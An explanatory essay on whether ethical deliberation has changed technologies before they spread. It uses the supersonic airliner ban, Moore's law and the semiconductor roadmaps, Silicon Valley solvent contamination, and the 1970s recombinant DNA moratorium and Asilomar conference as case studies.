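# Whether ethical deliberation has shaped technologies before they spread

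## What it means for deliberation to change a technology

Ethical deliberation about a technology is organised argument about whether and how people should develop it. Scientists, officials, ethicists and citizens conduct it in conferences, committees, parliaments and campaigns. One form is public consultation, which asks people outside the field for their views before a decision and may bind the decision-maker or only advise. People have deliberated in these ways about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, embryo research and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Other technologies have spread with hardly any deliberation. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) includes the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill among innovations that drew little public or media attention at first but that people later called revolutions.

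People disagree about whether ethical deliberation makes any difference to a technology. To do so, it would have to change the technology's trajectory, meaning which versions people build, how fast, and for what use. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe how the technology would have developed without the deliberation. A ban is weak evidence of influence if nobody still wanted the technology, and deliberation may have changed the form of a technology even if it is now used everywhere.

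Deliberation can have any effect from stopping a technology completely to not changing it at all. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrain technologies, including the laser, weather and encryption examples in the table.

| Effect | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped | Nobody builds the technology, or nobody puts it to a particular use | A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them in battle |
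| Delayed | Development goes ahead, but later | In 1974 and 1975 biologists held back some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms |
| Redirected | People build a different version or find a different use | A 1977 convention barred the gravest hostile uses of weather modification and left peaceful cloud seeding alone |
| Made subject to conditions | Development goes ahead under rules | British laboratories need a licence to do research on human embryos |
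| No detectable effect | Development goes on as it would have anyway | American export controls in the 1990s failed to contain strong encryption, because code crosses borders easily |

The scale records what happened but not what caused it. The convention on weather modification, for example, may have forbidden something that nobody could do. Sandberg notes that cloud seeding during the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather control still does not exist.

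### Inevitability and choice

Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and that society adapts to the result. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a related but more careful claim, the technology completion conjecture. It states that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg illustrates it with the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s, which engineers had mostly built by 1991. On this view, a ban does little more than delay a technology, because given enough people and centuries, somebody will do whatever can be done.

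Critics of determinism look at shorter periods and see choices. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology*, a comparative volume on nuclear power, computing and biotechnology, calls determinism an inadequate account of history. Bauer proposes that public resistance affects innovation as acute pain affects a person, by signalling that something is going wrong, drawing attention to it and altering what happens next. This is a hypothesis, and resistance, like pain, can be ignored. Historians disagree about how open the choices are. Some believe that a little luck or better marketing in the early years of the motor industry could have given steam or electric cars a permanent lead. Others think the petrol engine would have won regardless of luck.

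Much of this disagreement is about the length of time in question. The conjecture concerns the whole future, so it is little help in judging decisions over decades. If it is true, it rules out only one of the five outcomes, a permanent stop. It is compatible with a delay of fifty years, with strict conditions, and with one version arriving before another. Sandberg argues that order can matter a great deal, since the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. The conjecture is also very hard to refute, because a believer can always answer that a technology nobody has built is merely late.

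### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing poses a more practical difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

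Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 designers could have altered it easily, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but the car has become entrenched. Other technologies have grown up around it, so changing it means changing many of them too. Genus and Stirling list other features that Collingridge thought made correction even harder, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Competition adds to the problem, because firms or nations that race each other tend to concentrate on improving a single trajectory and stop looking for alternatives.

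Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from petrol cars, they could not have decided how much to spend on monitoring it either. Croy responds that prediction is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. This seems right, and it narrows the dilemma. Early deliberation has its best chance of working where people can already see or measure part of the harm.

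In practice, public argument has tended to start late. Bauer estimated the gap in Europe between the first innovations and public controversy at about 20 years for nuclear energy, 12 to 15 for information technology and 8 to 10 for biotechnology. The gap was shrinking, but three technologies, tracked through the German and Italian press, are weak evidence of a trend. Late argument has another weakness, as the work of Nickel and colleagues shows, because a technology can change the values by which people judge it. The contraceptive pill, for example, helped shift public discussion of sex from chastity and fidelity towards privacy and reproductive autonomy. A society that deliberates after such a change may approve of what it would have refused before, and it is not obvious which judgement deserves more weight.

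### When deliberation deserves the credit

Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence.

- The deliberation came before wide use. Argument that begins once millions of people depend on a technology can still lead to regulation, but it did not shape what spread.
- Someone with power changed a decision because of it. Stated reasons, votes and withdrawn funds are evidence of this. A wise report that nobody acted on is not.
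- Cost, technical failure or lack of demand does not explain the outcome as well. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, and the bans have held. Sandberg puts this down simply to very low demand.
- The change lasted and held in other countries. Otherwise the deliberation may only have moved the work abroad or put it off until the next government.

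Even good tests give misleading results when the list of cases is bad, and most lists are bad in two ways. First, they leave out successes that people have forgotten. A technology abandoned early leaves behind no industry, no users and often no name, and a funder who rejects a proposal on ethical grounds makes no headlines, while the failures stay in daily use. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has tried to narrow this gap with a survey of abandoned technologies. Second, they credit protesters with killing projects that were going to lose money anyway. Popular history also adds some doubtful cases. Sandberg finds scant evidence, for example, for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, which writers on technology bans often cite.

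A further problem would remain even with a longer list of cases. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work where the technology needs large and expensive infrastructure, and where few people want it. High cost and weak demand also stop technologies that nobody has banned. So the cases in which deliberation appears to have succeeded will include a disproportionate number in which the technology would have failed anyway.

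### The American supersonic airliner

The supersonic airliner is often on these lists, and it involved at least two decisions that should be judged separately. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a sonic boom, a thunder-like crack. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to help develop such an airliner and pay most of the cost. Sonic booms were easier to foresee than the car's harms had been, because military jets could already produce them.

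From February to July 1964, the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) sent Air Force jets over Oklahoma City to make 1,253 sonic booms, up to eight a day. Thousands of people complained. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed residents, and by the end about a quarter said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. This was close to a public consultation, although residents had no say in whether the tests happened. It had no visible effect on the supersonic airliner programme at the time, and at the end of 1966 the government chose Boeing's design and carried on.

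Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program in March 1971 by refusing it further money, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. Public objection clearly came before wide use, and people with power made the decision. But economic objections may explain the result instead of ethical ones. Opponents included campaigners against noise and pollution, but also prominent economists who thought the aircraft a poor use of public money. The vote was so close that either objection could have decided it, and the roll call does not show which one did. The refusal also did not stop other countries from building such aircraft. Britain and France built Concorde, and the Soviet Union built the Tu-144.

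The 1973 ban on supersonic flight is a clearer case. The FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special authorisation, three years before Concorde first carried paying passengers in 1976. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposal to repeal the ban, attributes it to "significant public backlash" against test flights in the 1960s and 1970s. Later accounts differ about how the objection reached the agency. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, points to opinion surveys, while the magazine Aerospace America points to complaints about annoyance and damage from military flights. The agency's reasoning in 1973 was more technical. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure to sonic booms, so the agency ruled out the speed that causes them. Cost is unlikely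 to have been the reason for the rule, because an aircraft that cannot make money does not need to be banned.

Cost and thin demand, rather than the ban, probably explain most of the absence of supersonic airliners. The ban allowed supersonic flights over the oceans, provided that no boom reached American soil. Yet only British Airways and Air France kept up a supersonic passenger service across the Atlantic, with fourteen Concordes between them, and they ended it in 2003. Ocean routes are an imperfect test of the ban's effect, because a manufacturer spreads its development costs over every aircraft it sells, and losing routes such as New York to Los Angeles meant fewer sales. Public objection therefore added to the cost of each aircraft.

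The ban on supersonic flight over land held for half a century, and several European countries adopted similar ones. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would force the change within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The FAA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target for a final rule and for a second one on take-off and landing noise.

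The proposal is called a repeal, but it keeps part of the old objection to sonic booms. An operator could fly faster than sound over land only after showing that the pressure of any boom at the surface stays within 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly a twentieth of Concorde's boom. One way to meet this limit is to fly at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground, as the manufacturer Boom Supersonic did in a demonstration in February 2025. The FAA writes that the concerns of 1973 "remain true today". But before publishing the proposal, it held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations. The general public could comment only after publication, until 17 August 2026.

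On the scale of effect, ordinary civil supersonic flight over American land has counted as stopped since 1973, and a final rule would move it to "made subject to conditions". The technology has also undergone some redirection, and the case that deliberation caused this is stronger than the case that it caused the absence of a supersonic fleet. Keeping a sonic boom from reaching the ground saves airlines no fuel, so manufacturers work on it mainly because people objected to the noise and a regulator acted on the objection.

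Repeal would also provide a rough test of the cost explanation. If airlines buy supersonic aircraft for inland routes once they are allowed to fly them, the ban was probably holding back a real market. Otherwise, cost was the main obstacle. The answer is some years off, since the FAA does not expect this rule alone to lead to even an application to certify a new aircraft type.

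## How computer chips shrank without a public decision

No legislature ever voted on whether computer chips should shrink, whereas Congress did vote on the supersonic airliner. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, mostly tiny switches called transistors. When manufacturers make the components smaller, more fit on a chip and each costs less. Engineers and managers in the chip industry largely set the direction and pace of this work, and governments helped pay for it.

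### Moore's law

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). The article is about cost. A chip with few components is poor value, because the silicon and the package cost much the same however little they hold. A chip with very many is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Between these extremes lies a number at which each component is cheapest. In 1965 it was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. (Sixteen doublings from the single transistor of 1959 give 65,536.)

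Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, broke the growth down into its causes in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together account for a 640-fold increase. Cleverer design, which wasted less of the surface, contributed the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought design could contribute only another factor of four, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

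The two forecasts differ greatly. Over twenty years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of components on a chip by 2^10, or 1,024, which would take it from 10,000 to about ten million. Doubling every year multiplies it by 2^20, which is more than a million.

After arguing in the 1965 article that such chips could be built, Moore asked "under what circumstances we should do it". He answered only in terms of minimising the cost of a given electronic function, as one would expect in a trade magazine.

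### From observation to plan

To shrink components, a chipmaker needs other companies to supply finer printing equipment, purer materials and better measuring instruments, which take years to develop. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, Moore designed the law as a business tool, and he and his closest associates promoted it because Intel could keep to it only if its suppliers did too. Decades later, however, Moore said he did not think anybody was planning their business around the 1975 forecast.

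Competition from Japan made planning more urgent. Japanese firms brought out the 64-kilobit memory chip almost two years before most American firms did, and by 1983 they held three-quarters of the world market for that type of memory. American companies and the federal government responded with SEMATECH, a research consortium for chip manufacturing. In 1988 Congress also set up a committee to write a national semiconductor strategy.

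Spencer and Seidel (2004), writing from inside SEMATECH, report in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the committee and the White House science office held a workshop in April 1991 for nearly 100 people from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government. Participants concluded that American firms could feasibly reach a particular level of miniaturisation by 2000, about one generation of chips ahead of schedule, though people in the industry doubted that the economics justified the faster pace.

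The industry's trade association then took over the work and put Moore in charge. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, and listed what each of the next five generations of chips would require, up to 2007. This became the first national roadmap. For the second, in 1994, the organisers assumed that the complexity of chips would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the assumption. That rate is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, which is faster than Moore had forecast in 1975.

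The roadmaps were mainly tables of targets. A company that made lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, could look up how fine a line its customers would need and when. Colours marked how ready the industry was to meet each target, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required. Engineers called a column of red cells the "red brick wall". According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, companies were to pay for development of the nearest two generations themselves. All parts of the industry would share research on the next two, and universities, consortia and government laboratories would lead on anything later.

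Kyu's main example is the memory cell, the part of a chip that stores one bit. In 2001 the planners could see that existing methods would fail in about twelve years, so researchers began looking for alternatives early. They had a solution by 2007 and had overcome the problem by 2013, barely in time. The American government also used the roadmap to help set its priorities for semiconductor research, and SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan.

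In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join their national roadmap, which became international. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Executive Summary* (2005) gives the affiliations of the 1,288 people who worked on that year's edition.

| Affiliation | Participants | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmakers | 677 | 53% |
| Consortia, research institutes and universities | 274 | 21% |
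| Suppliers of equipment and materials | 263 | 20% |
| Others | 74 | 6% |

There is no category for trade unions, consumer groups or people who lived near the factories, although a few could be among the unexplained "others". The organisers also held public conferences to hear from the wider semiconductor industry. A working group on environment, safety and health looked for safer ways to make the planned chips, but its remit did not cover the plan itself.

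### Whether the law drove the industry

The historian Cyrus Mody compares competing views of Moore's law in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the trend is inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock thinks it is more like an act of Congress, which the leading companies in effect passed because they needed a common target. Others call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a company that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule has to keep to it too.

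In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi argues that Moore's law was never valid and never drove the industry, and that people kept redefining it to fit the data. Some of his evidence is strong. The chip that Moore cited in 1975 as proof of his first forecast held about 16,000 bits, well short of the 65,000 components he had forecast, and Intel soon withdrew it. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, and for a time in the 1990s only every 54 months.

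Although transistor counts did not double on a regular schedule, Tuomi's figures fit Moore's two-year version of the law fairly well over the whole period. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million by then, which is too high by only a quarter after 29 years. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, predicts about 1.5 billion, or about 35 times the actual number, but Moore never proposed that version for chips in general. The close fit of the two-year version is partly luck, because later processors included a lot of memory, which packs more densely.

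The roadmaps cannot have created the trend, because it is much older. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors dates the quadrupling of memory every three years to the mid-1970s, almost two decades before the first roadmap. The industry also did not always meet the planners' targets. In 2001 the planners expected a memory cell of 0.038 square micrometres by 2005, but in the 2005 edition they raised the figure to 0.051. They also set 2012 as the date for moving to larger, 450-millimetre silicon wafers, but chipmakers never made the move. In the late 1990s, however, many companies brought out new generations faster than the old three-year cycle, because their chips were growing too large to be economical.

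Judging by this record, the schedule looks more like a management tool than a prophecy. Companies followed it while it was profitable and departed from it when it was not. The roadmaps probably helped to sustain the pace by giving thousands of specialists the same deadlines, though Kyu notes that researchers have not studied their impact well. The changes of pace are also hard to reconcile with Kelly's view. Physics limited what was possible, but people chose how fast to go within those limits.

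Mody points out that the chief executives making those choices were largely locked in, because each believed that competitors and collaborators were locked in as well. He writes that everybody else had "little and only indirect say".

### Where the public did intervene

People outside the chip industry changed how it made chips, starting with its use of chemicals. Chipmakers cleaned silicon with large quantities of solvents, which many stored in underground tanks. In the Mountain View Voice's *Chronicling the dirty side of techville* (2016), the historian Christophe Lécuyer places the turning point around 1980. A series in the San Jose Mercury News exposed safety lapses in the factories, injured workers sued, and the Sunnyvale Fire Department found 900 violations at a Signetics chip plant. Companies responded by fitting double pipes for hazardous chemicals, monitoring for toxic leaks and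 training their staff.

Then, in December 1981, a leaking tank was discovered at Fairchild's plant in South San Jose. More than 40,000 gallons of solvent had escaped into the ground. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports in *Fairchild Semiconductor Corp. (South San Jose Plant)* that trichloroethane and other solvents contaminated part of an aquifer that supplied drinking water to an estimated 65,000 people, and that one municipal well had to close. The plant had opened only in 1977, and it closed in 1983.

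Lorraine Ross, who lived in the nearby Los Paseos neighbourhood, noticed a large number of birth defects there and spoke up. She and her neighbours reported 31 birth defects and 34 miscarriages, according to Metroactive, a local news site, which credits the resulting publicity with leading to a $1 billion statewide clean-up programme. State health researchers later confirmed that birth defects and miscarriages had both been unusually common in the neighbourhood, but they could not show that the water was the cause. The residents' campaign succeeded without proof of the harm they feared most, because the leak alone was enough to justify a clean-up.

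Other companies soon reported leaks too. The EPA listed 19 contaminated sites in the South Bay, among them Intel's plant in Mountain View, where the company dug out about 4,600 cubic yards of soil. The cleanup has lasted far longer than the factories did. In September 2023 officials signed the EPA's *Sixth Five-Year Review Report for National Semiconductor Corporation Superfund Site*, which also covers a neighbouring chip plant.

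The evidence of harm was better inside the factories. From the mid-1980s, several studies found that women who worked in chip fabrication had more miscarriages than other employees. The suspected cause was certain glycol ethers, solvents used in the light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits, and manufacturers replaced them with other chemicals. Campaigners also pressed Congress to reserve part of SEMATECH's budget for cleaner ways of making the next generation of chips. Even if they had fully succeeded, the roadmap's targets would have stayed in place.

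On the scale of effect, public pressure imposed conditions on chip production and redirected some of its chemistry. This influence passes most of the tests for crediting deliberation. Companies changed their practices under scrutiny, and saving money does not explain why they would pay for double pipes. The influence fails the test of timing because chips were already in wide use. Its reach was also limited, because chipmakers opened factories around the world in the 1990s and Californian regulators had no authority over those factories.

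The pressure had no detectable effect on miniaturisation. Memory chips kept quadrupling in capacity every three years from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, including during the lawsuits and clean-ups. But this is weak evidence that the public could not have changed the direction of the technology, because hardly anyone tried. The residents of Los Paseos wanted clean water and the workers wanted safe jobs, and neither demand required chips to stop shrinking. The case does show that a technology can transform society without public deliberation about its direction.

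### Whether there was anything to consult on

A defender of the industry could reply that there was never a decision to put to the public. A supersonic airliner has one main use and one obvious nuisance, whereas a cheaper transistor can go into almost anything. In 1965 Moore correctly predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, but a citizen who believed him would still have known little about how people would use these things or whom they would harm. This is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, because the effects of a general-purpose technology depend on inventions that nobody has yet made.

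The defender could add that the public expressed its preferences by buying. The armed forces were early customers, and Moore wrote that integrated circuits were already almost mandatory in new military systems. Buyers could also hold the industry back. Tuomi recounts that chipmakers in the late 1960s struggled to find uses for the most complex chips they could make, until calculators and computer memory provided a market. In the mid-1980s Intel stopped making memory chips because it saw no prospect of earning back a $400 million investment in new facilities.

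Purchases are a poor substitute for a public decision, though. Buying a calculator shows that the buyer thinks it is worth the price, but not whether they accept solvents in the groundwater. The people of Los Paseos bore that risk whether or not they owned anything with a chip in it. Tuomi thinks that demand played a limited role and that the industry advanced largely independently of what users needed. That seems overstated given his own examples, but customers mostly chose among the chips on offer, without choosing how fast the next generation would arrive.

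The claim that there was no decision is also not quite true. The 1991 workshop, which the federal government co-sponsored, discussed the specific question of whether to speed up miniaturisation by a generation. Congress had set up the committee behind the workshop and was helping to fund SEMATECH, so it could have asked for wider views before spending the money. Citizens could have said a good deal about the harm to workers' health and groundwater, which was already measurable, though not much about uses that did not yet exist.

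If the public had been consulted, it might well not have asked for slower progress. Elected politicians did have a say, and they wanted American companies to catch up with Japan. Many voters might well have agreed, especially if they also expected cheaper electronics. A consultation would more likely have brought the safety measures forward than changed the size of the transistors.

Kyu reports that the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, which left advanced production to a few large companies. That concentration later gave governments a chokepoint, an essential step that someone can control, and they used it to restrict exports of AI chips. By then, stopping miniaturisation would have been easier to enforce than in 1965 but much more costly, because most of the economy depended on chips.

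## Scientists who paused their own research on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Unlike chipmakers, who never stopped to ask whether they should keep shrinking components, some molecular biologists paused their research. In July 1974, eleven of them called for a worldwide moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA until people better understood the dangers. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms and is usually copied inside bacteria. The technique had no practical use yet. Fifty years later, another group of scientists asked the world not to make mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to create.

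### How the pause came about

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry foreign genes into cells. Part of the plan was to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the idea in June at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. It alarmed one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg then consulted other scientists and, that autumn, postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. Fredrickson had a stake in the outcome, because he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

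The worry was reasonable, because SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of the known viruses caused cancer in humans. Andrew Lewis, a virologist and one of the most cautious attendees, left less concerned.

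Joining DNA then became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference that an enzyme from his laboratory could help splice DNA from different sources. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards, and on the last morning the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that only a slim majority wanted to publish the letter. It appeared in *Science* in September.

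The Academy turned to Berg, who met six other scientists for a day in April 1974. Some were ready to ask for a wide moratorium, while others thought this would infringe on researchers' freedom to choose their own experiments. They agreed to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They asked only that researchers think carefully before doing experiments with other animal DNA, a much larger category. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

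*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen of Stanford signed the committee's letter although they were not members. Fredrickson repeats an account in which Cohen threatened to write his own letter after discovering that nobody at the April meeting was an expert on plasmids, the small rings of DNA he worked with. Whatever their motives, their signatures mattered because few people were better able to do the experiments.

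The request soon had official force in Europe. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments. French officials imposed a similar moratorium when they reviewed research grants. In the United States the pause was voluntary, although one supplier of the cutting enzymes stated in a notice enclosed with a shipment that it supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the experiments in the letter.

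### The meeting at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg drew up the final invitation list, and the journalists agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the scientists were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". He remembered them queueing for a payphone during the breaks to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of. On the second day a working group proposed sorting experiments into six classes and said that nobody should carry out those in the sixth. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for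 an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months.

Berg later recalled that the debate turned when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and applying stricter safety rules to the riskier ones. Until then, participants had tended to argue as if they had to allow everything or nothing. On the third evening, the lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for injuries and that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Their concern about safety was real, since they had stopped work before anyone forced them to, but by the end they were also protecting their independence.

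The organisers wrote a statement overnight and presented it on the last morning. One of them, the British molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, prompted a vote on its main point, that work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Shortly before lunch Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, although participants had not seen the final wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text he had not read. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, voted in favour because, without time to consider all the issues, he could not be completely negative. The agreement was therefore less solid than the lopsided vote made it look. Still, within a day a new NIH advisory committee had adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

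### How the rules worked

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principles that researchers should make containment an essential part of the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

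| Estimated risk | Laboratory | Bacteria and carriers of DNA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Good ordinary practice, such as laboratory coats and no eating or smoking | No special requirement |
| Low | Entry for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that could release fine droplets | Existing ones allowed, with safer ones to replace them |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters and air pressure that keeps air from flowing out | Only ones with a much weaker ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
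| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of waste and exhaust air | Only ones that have passed rigorous tests and can grow nowhere else |

Rules about rooms and clothing already existed for work with dangerous microbes. The newer idea was to use weakened organisms, which Brenner championed at the meeting. Physical containment depends on people following procedures, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory should die even if somebody makes a mistake. If the two kinds of protection fail independently, their failure rates multiply. For example, if one bacterium in 10,000 escaped from the room and one escaped bacterium in a million survived, only one in ten billion would do both. Berg and colleagues expected weakened organisms to improve safety by many orders of magnitude, but told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them.

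This also gave scientists a reason to work on safety. High-containment laboratories were scarce and expensive, and better evidence that the weakened organisms could not spread would allow scientists to use lower-containment ones. Participants agreed to share improved organisms freely.

Some experiments remained off limits at every containment level, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, used toxin genes, or grew large batches of organisms that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and called for regular revision, up or down.

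NIH took another 16 months to turn the statement into working guidelines. Many scientists thought its committee's first complete draft was weaker than the Asilomar agreement, and 48 biologists signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December 1975. Fredrickson then presented it to a second panel that included ethicists, students and a judge, and invited groups such as the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth to comment. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

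NIH had no legal power to regulate research, so it could set conditions only for its own staff and the laboratories it funded, which included a large share of the leading ones in the field. The government later extended the guidelines to companies by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Some cities, notably Cambridge, Massachusetts, added their own conditions.

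### Whether scientists obeyed

In 1997, when the American government was considering a moratorium on human cloning, its bioethics commission asked the physician Robert Cook-Deegan how well earlier moratoria had worked. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, he found no known breaches of the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research and two known breaches of the guidelines that replaced it.

The first breach happened in San Francisco in early 1977. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, copied the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich apparently did not realise that approval and certification were different, and a colleague made the same mistake with another gene. Ullrich learned of the problem at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March.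 He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe than the first. The heads of the laboratories announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for Science revealed in September.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, committed the other breach deliberately. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He also broke the rules that protect human subjects, a violation that Cook-Deegan considers far more serious. Cline had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

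A third case, at Harvard, turned out to be confusion over paperwork, but it is perhaps the best evidence that the guidelines had some influence on scientists' behavior. Charles Thomas, the scientist involved, thought the dangers of recombinant DNA were imaginary and publicly complained about the guidelines, but investigators found that he had followed them.

Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they believed in the danger, and later because they knew a breach could make the public distrust the whole field. They had also committed themselves in front of reporters. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats the 1975 meeting as a kind of performance, in which scientists took on responsibility by declaring it before witnesses. Cook-Deegan adds that more burdensome or less flexible rules would probably have led to more breaches.

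The record is good, but it covers only breaches that somebody discovered. The NIH office in charge admitted it was "desperately understaffed", and it was a journalist who exposed the San Francisco case. During the pause itself, though, academic scientists had little to gain from secret experiments, because they win credit by publishing, and publishing would have given them away. A military programme does not need to publish. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

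### What the pause changed

The fears faded as evidence accumulated. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous pathogen. Those at later workshops reached similar conclusions, partly because of the new weakened strains. NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. It then moved many experiments to lower risk categories and allowed others that it had previously ruled out. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work had proved generally safe and the advisory committee was in some ways winding down. The committee then began reviewing proposals to put DNA into patients.

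Deliberation deserves credit for the delay. It came before the technology was widely used, and funders acted on it at once. Researchers were racing one another to do the work, so cost and weak demand do not explain why they stopped. The effect also spread abroad. According to the chronology in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the European Molecular Biology Organization sent a delegation to the Asilomar meeting and reported to its member governments in July 1975. A French committee used the meeting's guidelines to set its own safety limits.

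The delay was short, however. The formal pause lasted about seven months, though Peterson says experiments resumed in mid-1976, when the guidelines came out, which would make the delay nearly two years. By the spring of 1977, researchers had copied their first mammalian gene. The changes to laboratory practice lasted much longer, and parts of the Asilomar agreement were still in the NIH guidelines when Fredrickson wrote in 1991.

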